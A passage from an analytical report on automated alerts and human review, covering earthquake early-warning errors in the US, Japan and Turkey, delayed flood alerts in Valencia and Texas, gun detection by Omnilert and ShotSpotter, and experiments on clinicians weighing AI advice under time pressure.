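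The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington with a network of seismometers. It needs data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the sensor that turns the screen sideways can also pick up a P-wave when the phone is lying still. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which looks for the same pattern from many other phones.

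The software locates the earthquake's origin mainly from when the wave reached each sensor, and estimates its magnitude from how strongly the ground moved. It then predicts the shaking in each area and alerts those where it expects shaking above a preset level. In Japan, all of this happens without human intervention, according to a 2014 paper for the Japan Meteorological Agency's technical committee. The software repeats the calculation as more data come in, so the alert area can grow.

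Estimating magnitude is the hardest part because the fault may still be breaking when the first estimate is due, and waiting for better data uses up the warning time. An estimate that is too low leaves people in danger without an alert, while one that is too high alarms people who will feel no shaking.

### What a 30-second check would cost

Suppose a town lies 100 km from where an earthquake starts, and the software sends its alert 8 seconds after the ground begins to break. The S-wave, which brings the strong shaking, takes about 29 seconds to reach the town, so people get about 21 seconds of warning. If someone spent 30 seconds checking the alert first, it would go out 38 seconds after the earthquake began, about 9 seconds after the strong shaking arrived.

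Even without a check, the alert comes too late for everyone within 28 km of the source. A check would extend that distance to 133 km, making the area without any warning about 23 times as large. That area would include most of the places where a moderately large earthquake does serious damage. Under the review condition given earlier, delaying the alert there does as much harm as never sending it, so a check could be worthwhile only if false alarms were very common or very harmful.

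False alarms can make trains brake and lead people to hurt themselves as they rush for cover. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 359 people in Istanbul were injured, mostly because of panic, after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near the city in April 2025. That earthquake was real, but a convincing false alert could frighten people too. Many recipients seem to accept the occasional unnecessary warning. In a Google survey of more than 1.5 million people, 79% of those who got an alert but felt no shaking still called it very helpful, Stogaitis reports. However, people who dislike the alerts may be less likely to answer the survey, or may have switched the alerts off.

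### Five false readings in Nevada

At 8:06 am on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in California and Nevada of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had happened. The alert set off phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles away.

The staff who monitor the system around the clock had no chance to stop the alert. They checked the data after it went out and removed the earthquake from the USGS website.

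In January, the USGS published a preliminary explanation, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had misread signals from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centers. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

The rule requiring four sensors should make such a coincidence extremely unlikely. If each station independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment, the chance that four given stations would all do so would be one in a trillion. But if three of them shared a communications link that failed equally often, a link failure and one other false reading would be enough, and the chance would rise to one in a million. These numbers are invented to illustrate why four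 readings are much weaker evidence when three of them can go wrong together.

USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and handles false triggers, and that the work was still under way on 13 January 2026. USGS could also count stations that share a link as one. That would have blocked the December alert, because the five stations would have counted as three, but it would delay real alerts where stations are sparse.

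The explanation took 40 days and came after some political pressure. Six days after the alert, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) published a letter in which members of Congress asked about the error and the criteria for sending alerts. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had earlier suggested that a faulty power system at one Nevada station was to blame. The fuller explanation is more useful because repairing one station would not have dealt with all five readings.

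SFist also describes a false alarm from October 2023, when a time zone mix-up, not a detection error, sent out a test alert at 3:19 am instead of 10:19 am. The article's more recent "false alerts", from March 2026, were reports of small earthquakes that the USGS's automated detection system produced by mistake. They set off no phone alarms, despite the article's headline.

In April 2026, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck western Nevada and triggered a ShakeAlert warning, according to FOX Weather's *Powerful magnitude 5.5 earthquake rattles western Nevada, northern California, multiple aftershocks reported*. The false alert in December had been for an earthquake in the same part of the state, so a reviewer who remembered it might well have hesitated to approve the April warning.

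Two months later, ShakeAlert overestimated a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California and alerted people as far away as Reno. Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, quotes Rowe as preferring an unnecessary alert to a system that draws its boundary too tightly and misses earthquakes that matter. Rowe is working on a proposal to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada, so she is not neutral, but her preference is reasonable when a false alarm means a few anxious minutes for most people.

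### Japan: a safeguard lost in an update

At 12:40 pm on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned an area stretching from Hokkaido in the north to the Tokai region in central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The strongest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, was 9.5. The agency forecast intensity 7, the top of Japan's scale for local shaking, in parts of the north.

The real earthquake, of magnitude 6.9, was near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The Japanese city of Hakodate recorded intensity 1. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, but trains had already stopped on part of the bullet-train line between Tokyo and Osaka. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reports that the agency had never before cancelled a warning to the public. Jiji Press reports that a separate fault kept the mobile operator NTT Docomo from delivering the alert to its customers,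 a failure that would have been very serious in a real disaster.

The agency published its findings a month later. In 2020, it had introduced a rule that the software ignore stations more than 700 km from an earthquake when calculating the magnitude. According to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*, someone left this rule out by mistake during a system update in 2022. The software therefore used data from about 1,800 km away.

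A second safeguard failed. According to Jiji Press's report on the findings, since 2023 the software was supposed to use the same location for calculating the magnitude and predicting the shaking, but the programmers had not applied that rule throughout the program. The software calculated a magnitude of 9.9 for a point far out in the Pacific, then moved the earthquake's estimated location to the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan, but kept the same magnitude.

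The 700 km rule itself came from an earlier false alarm. The agency has explained several of these publicly:

| Date | What happened | Who received a warning | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Magnitude 2.3, too weak to feel | Regions from Kanto to Kyushu | Noise from a faulty seabed seismometer |
| January 2018 | Magnitudes 4.4 and 3.9 at the same time, in different regions | Kanto and Fukushima | The software treated two earthquakes as one |
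| July 2020 | Magnitude 5.8, with no shaking felt | 15 prefectures | A wrong location and data from over 800 km away gave a magnitude of 7.3 |
| June 2024 | Magnitude 6.0, with fairly strong shaking in two prefectures | 26 prefectures | S-waves mixed in with P-waves gave a magnitude of 7.4 |

The Japan Meteorological Agency explains mistakes quickly. Its *平成30年1月5日11時02分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018) gives the cause of the January 2018 false alarm and came out the same day. The agency announced the 700 km rule eight days after the 2020 error. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported the cause of the 2024 error within about a week.

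It also publishes a yearly accuracy score. Hayashimoto (2020) reports in *2020 年の緊急地震速報発表状況について* that the score had been above 80% for several years but fell to 68.0% in 2020, mainly because of the July false alarm. Prompt reports and scores let outsiders judge the system, but the 700 km rule was still missing from the software for about four years before anyone noticed.

A better protection would be to run every new version of the software on the data from past false alarms before it goes live. The 2014 paper describes how the agency replayed the August 2013 data through a method then in development, which recognised the seabed noise as a separate event. Replaying the 2020 data in the same way in 2022 would probably have revealed the missing rule.

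Reporters also asked why nothing had stopped an estimate as implausible as 9.9. UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停* reports that the first estimates had been between 6 and 7, close to the true magnitude, and that the official at the press conference could not yet explain the jump. A limit on the magnitude would be safer than blocking any sudden jump, which would be dangerous because estimates for great earthquakes are supposed to rise quickly. If an estimate exceeded anything ever recorded, the software could return to its previous estimate, which in this case was nearly right.

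One false alarm can badly distort the record of a system that issues few warnings. The 2014 paper lists ten public warnings between October 2012 and the end of 2013, covering 200 districts. Only 79 districts (40%) had shaking of intensity 4 or more, the level the warnings are for. Of the other 121 districts, 83 received the single false alarm of August 2013. Without it, the share rises to 68%, far higher than the 18% of Copenhagen's alerts that were true.

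The system also issued no public warning for five of the 14 earthquakes that reached at least "lower 5" on the Japanese scale in roughly the same period. Human approval could not have helped in those cases, because the software had not proposed a warning for anyone to approve.

### Google's missed warnings in Turkey

At 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey, and a second of magnitude 7.5 followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people.

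Google's alert system was running when the first earthquake struck Turkey. Its "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. Its "Be Aware" alert, for lighter shaking, makes no sound in that mode. "Take Action" could have given about 10 million people near the earthquake up to 35 seconds' notice, but Google sent only 469 of these alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Half a million people got the quieter alert while most were asleep.

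The software had estimated the magnitude of the first earthquake at between 4.5 and 4.9, when it was actually 7.8. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases about 22,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. For the second earthquake, the estimate reached 6.3, and Google sent 8,158 of the louder alerts and nearly four million of the quieter ones.

Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* attributes the failure partly to software that tracked an earthquake for only 10 seconds, although a fault that produces a magnitude 7.8 can keep breaking for a minute or more. The software also relied on phones that gave noisy readings and responded late. Google has since extended the tracking time to 30 seconds, become more selective about which phones it uses, and stopped the quieter alert from making phones vibrate, because the vibration had interfered with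 their measurements.

Google then ran the first earthquake through the revised software. The magnitude estimate began at 4.6 and rose to 7.4 after 24 seconds, which would have sent the louder alert to 10 million phones. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the engineers had changed the software to correct its mistakes on this earthquake. In the rerun, strong shaking would still have spread about 84 km by the time the estimate reached 7.4, so many people nearest the source would have had little or no warning unless a lower estimate had already triggered the louder alert.

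The public didn't learn most of this for more than two years. In 2023, Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well". The details appeared in July 2025, when *Science* published *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Stogaitis's article for Google about the paper gives magnitude 7.8 as the top of the range of earthquakes detected, but omits that the software had estimated that earthquake's magnitude at below 5.

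Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated by the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, said some governments might decide they did not need a warning system because Google had one. To decide sensibly, a government would need to know how often Google's system fails, but TechSpot notes that the algorithms are proprietary, which limits outside scrutiny. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems, but many of the 98 countries it covers have no such system.

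### A small error near Istanbul

The magnitude 6.2 earthquake of April 2025 was a fairer test. Google's software detected it 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi and colleagues, who all work at Google, report in their summary that the system achieved "90% true positives and 99% precision".

Those figures are for the quieter alert and weak shaking. The louder alert did much worse. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking and should have received it, but only about 117,000 of them (roughly 1%) were in the area that received it, and it reached them 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had begun. Almost all the louder alerts that went out in time were for areas offshore.

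The software's final estimate of the magnitude was 6.04 instead of 6.2, which made the alert area too small to cover most of the people who needed the louder alert. That error of 0.16 is smaller than Google's typical error for a first estimate, 0.25. If it can leave almost everyone without the louder alert, the threshold leaves too little margin. Google could send the louder alert at a lower predicted intensity and accept more unnecessary alarms. A person can make that choice carefully, months before an earthquake.

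Most of those 8 million people had already received the quieter alert, and the earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., when more people would notice it. In Istanbul, about 75 km from the source, the alert arrived roughly 5 seconds before the shaking. At the typical speeds used above, the S-wave would have reached the city about 15 seconds after the first alert. Istanbul may have been alerted later because it was outside the first alert area, which Google enlarged as its estimate rose. If so, most of the warning time passed while the software became more certain, and even a very quick human check would have taken up the rest.

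In a voluntary survey of 67,056 recipients, 92% called the alert useful, although half said it came before the shaking and 23% said it came afterwards. Recipients' ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an alert arrived in time to protect them.

### Valencia: twelve hours from red warning to phone alert

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for rain in parts of Valencia province at about 7:30 am. The regional government sent an emergency message to phones at 8:11 pm. By then, floodwater was running through the streets of several towns. About 230 people died in the province.

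The clearest measurements came from the Poyo ravine, which runs through some of the worst-hit towns. Just after noon, the national river authority emailed the regional emergency center that the flow had reached 264 cubic metres a second. The flow then dropped, and an email at 4:13 pm put it at about 29. The next email about the ravine, at 6:43 pm, put it at 1,686.

The regional government was responsible for deciding whether to send a phone alert, and its interior minister was in charge of the emergency response. An emergency committee began meeting at 5 pm. The alert went out more than three hours later, 88 minutes after the 6:43 email.

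These times are well established, but who was to blame is disputed. The regional government faulted the river authority for sending no email about the Poyo for two and a half hours. The national government replied that the readings were available online throughout and that the river authority took part in the committee's meeting. An investigating judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, treated the alert as the region's responsibility and described it as late and wrong in content. The alert advised people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs. In March 2025 the judge named the former interior minister and a senior emergency official as suspects, which is not a finding of guilt.

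Both sides' arguments point to the same weakness, which is that the readings could not trigger an alert automatically. Somebody had to notice a number, pass it on and persuade a committee to act.

### Kerr County: a request at 4:22 am

The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, Texas, at 1:14 am on 4 July 2025 and a more urgent flash flood emergency at 4:03 am. Its forecasters can send such warnings to phones without the county's approval.

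The county, where more than 115 people died in the flood, had its own system, CodeRED, for sending messages to local residents. In a recording of emergency radio traffic, a firefighter reports at 4:22 am that water has covered a road sign near the Guadalupe River and asks whether the county can send a CodeRED message telling people in Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher replies that a supervisor has to approve it. Accounts differ, but the first messages seem to have arrived more than an hour later, and some residents said theirs came after 10 am.

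The recording shows that the dispatcher could not send the message alone, but it is much less certain how many people a faster message would have saved. The river was already very high at 4:22, mobile reception is poor along parts of it, and some people had slept through the federal alerts or never received them. Nobody senior was at hand to take charge either. The county's emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep during those hours.

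### Would triggers approved in advance have helped?

Officials can approve a flood alert before there is a flood by agreeing on the message, the area that should get it and the event that triggers it, such as a river gauge passing a certain level. When that event happens, the alert goes out without another decision. Earthquake systems already work this way, and their failures suggest that the trigger should not depend on a single gauge, or on several that share one communications link. They also suggest that someone should retest the trigger after every software update, and that the agency should be able to cancel a false alert within a few minutes.

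Cancelling a false alert quickly requires separate planning. After Japan's false alarm of August 2013, television and radio stations kept telling people to take care because nobody had told the stations to stop. The agency then agreed with broadcasters that if no strong shaking followed a warning, it would announce this in a notice within two to three minutes. The formal cancellation in October 2026 took eight minutes.

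Kerr County could have set a simple trigger without new sensors or software. It could have allowed any dispatcher to send a prewritten message when a firefighter at the river requested it, or as soon as the Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency. The first rule might have gotten the message out more than an hour sooner, and the second would have triggered it 19 minutes before the firefighter asked.

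Valencia is a harder case. An alert triggered by the morning's red warning might have reached the whole province many hours before the water came, and people might have stopped taking it seriously by evening. An alert triggered by the flow in the Poyo at noon would have gone out shortly before the flow fell, and would have looked like a false alarm all afternoon. But the same trigger could have sent a second alert when the water rose again, without an email or the committee's agreement. The flow passed the trigger level on its way to 1,686 cubic metres per second, so the second alert would have gone out before 6:43 pm, at least 88 minutes earlier than the real one.

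Unlike an earthquake, a flood usually leaves time for a short check. A duty officer could take about five minutes to compare the reading with another gauge, a camera or the latest emergency calls. The safest arrangement would put the officer on the loop, meaning that the alert goes out after five minutes unless the officer stops it. People would then still get the warning if the officer were asleep, in a meeting or waiting for a supervisor.

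Such a trigger would sometimes produce false alerts, and people have to do more in response to a flood alert than to an earthquake alert. They may have to leave home in the dark, and some may drive into floodwater. The message therefore needs as much thought as the threshold. In a town like those below the Poyo, "go upstairs now" is safer advice than "leave", and people lose very little by following it if the water never comes.

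## Gun detection: alarms checked by a person within a minute

A false gun alarm can be more dangerous than a false flood alert because it can send armed police to someone who has no idea why they have come. Companies that sell gun detection usually have their staff check the software's detections before the police act on them, whereas earthquake agencies let software send alerts unchecked. The staff have a minute or two at most, because a real attacker may already be shooting.

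Omnilert's software searches security camera images for guns, while ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire. In Baltimore County, Maryland, school officials cancelled a false Omnilert alarm within two minutes, but the police still came and handcuffed four teenagers. The people who review ShotSpotter's alarms often cannot find out whether their decisions were right.

### Two checks before the police

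According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, the camera system's software looks for objects that resemble firearms and estimates the likelihood of a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the picture and decide whether to forward it to the school system.

The school system's safety staff then check the alert again. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), they either validate it and notify the police or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes."

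### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The software calculated a 90% probability that he had a gun, according to a lawsuit the four students later filed, and Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert.

Most of the times listed below come from the school system's review. The dispatch time comes from the students' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The number of recipients comes from a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, as described in The Baltimore Banner.

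| Time | What happened | Who received the message |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert | Five people in the school system and ten in the police department |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | The same people, through an automatic notice |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the original alert | The school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
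| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers | Officers responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives | |

The complaint says at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the teenagers to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun. One officer reportedly told them "AI is not the best."

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the alert was canceled after the search. That is probably wrong, because the school system and the students, who are now opponents in court, both say it was canceled within about two minutes.

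### How a cancelled alarm reached the police

Three people had recognised the mistake 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. According to school officials, their check failed to protect the students because the principal acted on the alert without knowing it had been cancelled.

The principal told the inspector general's investigators about opening the alert from a text message, watching the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. The principal then tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation, which came as a separate text message. The original link still led to a video of a boy with a suspicious object in his hand.

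The alarm then went to people who may never have received the cancellation. The resource officer called the precinct because it was after school hours, and the precinct sent officers to look for a person with a weapon. They were not told the most important fact, that three people had already rejected the alert. Ten people in the police department had been sent the original alert, but nobody connected the cancellation with the new call. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit also alleges the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

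The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal overrode the cancellation. If the principal's account is right, the principal had not seen the cancellation and so could not have decided to override it. This matters for the remedy, because a rule against overriding cancellations would not have stopped someone who believed the alert was still active.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled." But its system could not ensure that people read the notice or passed it on. The company and the then superintendent had earlier defended the system, saying it worked as designed, which is a fair description of the first two minutes.

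### Making a cancellation stick

The school system promised to include reminders about Omnilert in its annual safety training. It told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior officials, and the police department agreed to remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts, and said staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

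Retraining was overdue. The school system provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training promised before the launch. But training depends on people remembering the procedure when they think a student has a gun. It would be safer for Omnilert to stamp "cancelled" across the video, so that anyone who opened the old link would see at once that the alert had been cancelled. That would probably have worked at Kenwood, since the complaint says the principal opened the alert and took the screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation.

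In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers also propose that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending officers. This check would happen just before the police leave, whichever route the alarm had taken. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert.

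It would work only if the dispatcher knew that the call was about an Omnilert alert, which a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" might not make clear. The dispatch system could instead display any recent cancellation from the same school whenever someone reports a weapon there. The dispatcher could then ask whether the caller had seen a gun or only a picture from the cameras. The system should not block the call, because a real gunman could arrive after a false alarm.

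The school system could also withhold alerts from principals until the safety staff have validated them. That would prevent this kind of mistake, but in a real attack a principal might have two fewer minutes to lock the doors.

### How many alarms need the police

Matthews reports the inspector general's figures in a Newsweek article produced with the help of an AI assistant. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required police notification.

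The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general did, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The share of alerts that needed the police is more useful, though, for deciding whether to send armed officers.

Engel puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. Spread evenly over its 165 schools, that would be about one per school every two weeks. The central safety staff would see more alerts in two days than a principal would in most of a year. This is a good reason to leave the decision with the central staff.

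Suppose that 1% of forwarded alerts are real and that reviewers stop 95% of the false ones. By the condition given earlier, review is then worthwhile if an armed response to a false alert does more than about 1/94 of the harm that the check adds, through delay or a wrong cancellation, when the gun is real. It very likely does. According to Engel, an officer thanked the Kenwood students for not running away because "that would have been a real problem." The 95% must count only false alerts that no longer lead to a police response, so it excludes correct cancellations that never reach the police.

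A reviewer also cannot correct the software when it misses a gun. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert on its cameras. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that, according to the complaint, a school district spokesman said the gunman had not been close enough to a camera to trigger the alarm.

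### What the students could contest

Officers had already pointed guns at Allen when the police showed him the picture that had set off the alarm. He disagreed that it looked like a gun. A family in Copenhagen could not get even this much explanation, since nobody there could show them what in a call had triggered an alert.

Omnilert attributed the mistake to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general said instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers.

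Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one racial group than another. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that testing the software can't answer.

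The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order to stop the school system from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

### How ShotSpotter locates and labels a bang

ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking, works out where a bang came from by comparing when the sound reached each of its microphones on rooftops and lampposts. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up the bang half a second before another, the source must be about 170 metres closer to the first. The points where this is true form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source should be where the two cross. Echoes can spoil the calculation because they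 travel further than the direct sound and arrive later.

The software then classifies the sound, for example as gunfire, fireworks or a helicopter. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording, looks at its waveform, and confirms or changes the label. The whole process is supposed to take less than a minute. If the reviewer decides it was gunfire, the police get an alert with the location.

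*Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023) describes the company's instructions to reviewers, which the Associated Press obtained. According to the instructions, one sign of gunfire is a waveform shaped like a Christmas tree lying on its side. The company said in 2021 that reviewers reversed the software's decision about 10% of the time. Reviewers therefore do more than approve the software's suggestions, but the figure does not show whether their changes were correct.

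It is hard to find out whether a ShotSpotter alarm was correct. ShotSpotter's reviewers have only the sound, whereas Baltimore's could look at the object. If the police find nothing, there may have been no shot, or the gunman may have left.

### What the audits counted

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. The report measured what the alerts led to, not how accurately the system identified gunshots. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

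New York City's comptroller published an audit in June 2024 that separated alerts the police could not confirm from those they had found to be wrong. Its figures for June 2023 were:

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed (no proof either way) | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded (not a shooting) | 47 | 5% |

The company objects that missing evidence does not prove an alert false. A revolver does not eject its cartridge cases, and a gunman can miss everyone and drive away before the police arrive. This is a good objection to calling 87% of New York's alerts false, but it does not show that the unconfirmed alerts were real. From the police findings alone, the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were real, to 95%, if all of them were.

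SoundThinking has advertised 97% accuracy, based on a study it commissioned. The study relied on police departments to report errors, so an alert that nobody could confirm or disprove would normally not count as an error. The figure is close to the top of New York's range largely because of how the study counted errors.

A city could get a better estimate by setting off fireworks and firing blanks at recorded times without telling the reviewers. This would show how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire and how often it misses shots. Blanks do not sound exactly like live rounds, but the testers would know what made each sound.

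An uncertain alert can still affect how the police treat people. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone. If many of those alerts were false, the reviewers' mistakes would make later stops seem more justified than they were.

### Changed labels in court

Defendants have sometimes obtained records showing that a person changed the software's label. The Associated Press describes two such cases in *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* (2021).

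In Chicago, prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a passenger in his car. His lawyers found that the ShotSpotter software had classified the sound as a firework before a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. They also accused the company of later changing the sound's recorded location, which the company denied. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence and then asked the judge to dismiss the case for insufficient evidence. By then, Williams had spent almost a year in jail. His lawyers could question the new label only because the change had been recorded, although the change did not prove that the reviewer was wrong.

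In Rochester, New York, police shot and wounded Silvon Simmons in 2016 and said he had fired at them first. ShotSpotter's software had attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After the police contacted the company, an analyst identified four gunshots, the number the police had fired. The company found a fifth after the police asked again. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge later overturned that conviction, saying the ShotSpotter evidence was unreliable.

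Other courts have accepted the technology. In *State v. Hill* (2014), Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld the use of ShotSpotter evidence in a murder trial. But a California appeal court ruled in *People v. Hardy* (2021) that a trial judge should not have admitted such evidence without first holding a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method.

Police need less evidence to stop someone than prosecutors need to convict them. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the scene of a ShotSpotter alert. But the judges also relied on 911 calls and the lack of other traffic, and doubted that a single alert would have been enough.

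To assess whether a reviewer was right to change a particular label, the defence needs the original recording and a log of every change, including who made it and why. The Rochester case shows that the log should also record whether the police had asked the company to look again. A hearing on the general method would not settle whether a particular change was right.

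## Experiments on review and explanation under time pressure

ShotSpotter's reviewers often never learn whether they labelled a sound correctly. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice, so they can count how often a hurried person catches it. Trauma doctors, pathologists and members of the public have taken part in such tests. Most of the results fit a pattern in which people who are short of time stay close to whichever came first, the machine's advice or their own judgement. They check the advice too little when they see it first, and once they have made their own judgement, even good advice may come too late to change it.

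### Trauma doctors and late advice

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested an aid for treating badly injured children. The 35 participants, from six American health systems, were nearly all surgeons, emergency physicians or critical care physicians. Each worked through 12 simulated cases online, based on real patients whose need for treatment was hard to judge. A recorded voice reported the findings over 73 to 108 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, both or neither.

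In three cases, participants had no AI. In another three, a display organised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the information display alone, which was not a significant difference. The difference between the two kinds of help was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations improved decisions more than the display alone did. Neither kind of help slowed the participants down.

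The timing of the answers adds to that doubt. In the cases with recommendations, participants chose about four in five final answers before the recommendation appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were correct, compared with 55% of early answers with the information display alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because when participants corrected an early mistake, their final answer no longer counted as early. The rest may be due to chance or to easier cases.

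Participants who had already answered rarely changed their answer when a recommendation appeared. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after a correct recommendation and abandoned 2 of 31 right answers after a wrong one. Late recommendations therefore did little harm, but they left uncorrected most of the mistakes they could have fixed.

Overall, participants saw a recommendation before finishing 274 decisions and got 168 of them right (61%). Following every recommendation would have given 203 right answers (74%). This shows that experienced reviewers can discard a lot of good advice, as Copenhagen's dispatchers did when they missed cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. It doesn't show that a real model would beat doctors, because the researchers chose how accurate the simulated one was.

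### When to show a recommendation

An earlier recommendation would have more influence but would probably be less accurate. Participants gave about half of their first answers after hearing only the ambulance crew's report and the first vital signs in the emergency department. Software giving advice at that point would have only the same information. If it waits for the examination, its advice can be more accurate, but by then the team may already be preparing the wrong treatment.

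Mastrianni and colleagues call this an accuracy-time trade-off. The best time to give advice probably depends on the treatment. Advice to get blood ready can come early because the team can still cancel the transfusion, but advice to operate should wait for more evidence.

The participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". A surgical trainee said that in a real emergency they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says".

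Some also feared legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation and the patient did badly. A written promise like the one UMass Memorial gave its triage nurses could ease that fear inside the hospital, but it would not bind a court. Disagreement about the recommendations is harder to fix. At the hospital where the researchers designed the display, a surgeon and an emergency physician lead the trauma team together, and they could waste time arguing if one trusts the recommendation and the other ignores it.

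### What a countdown does to reliance

The trauma experiment put everyone under time pressure, so it could not measure the pressure's effect. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied the pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason for each recommendation.

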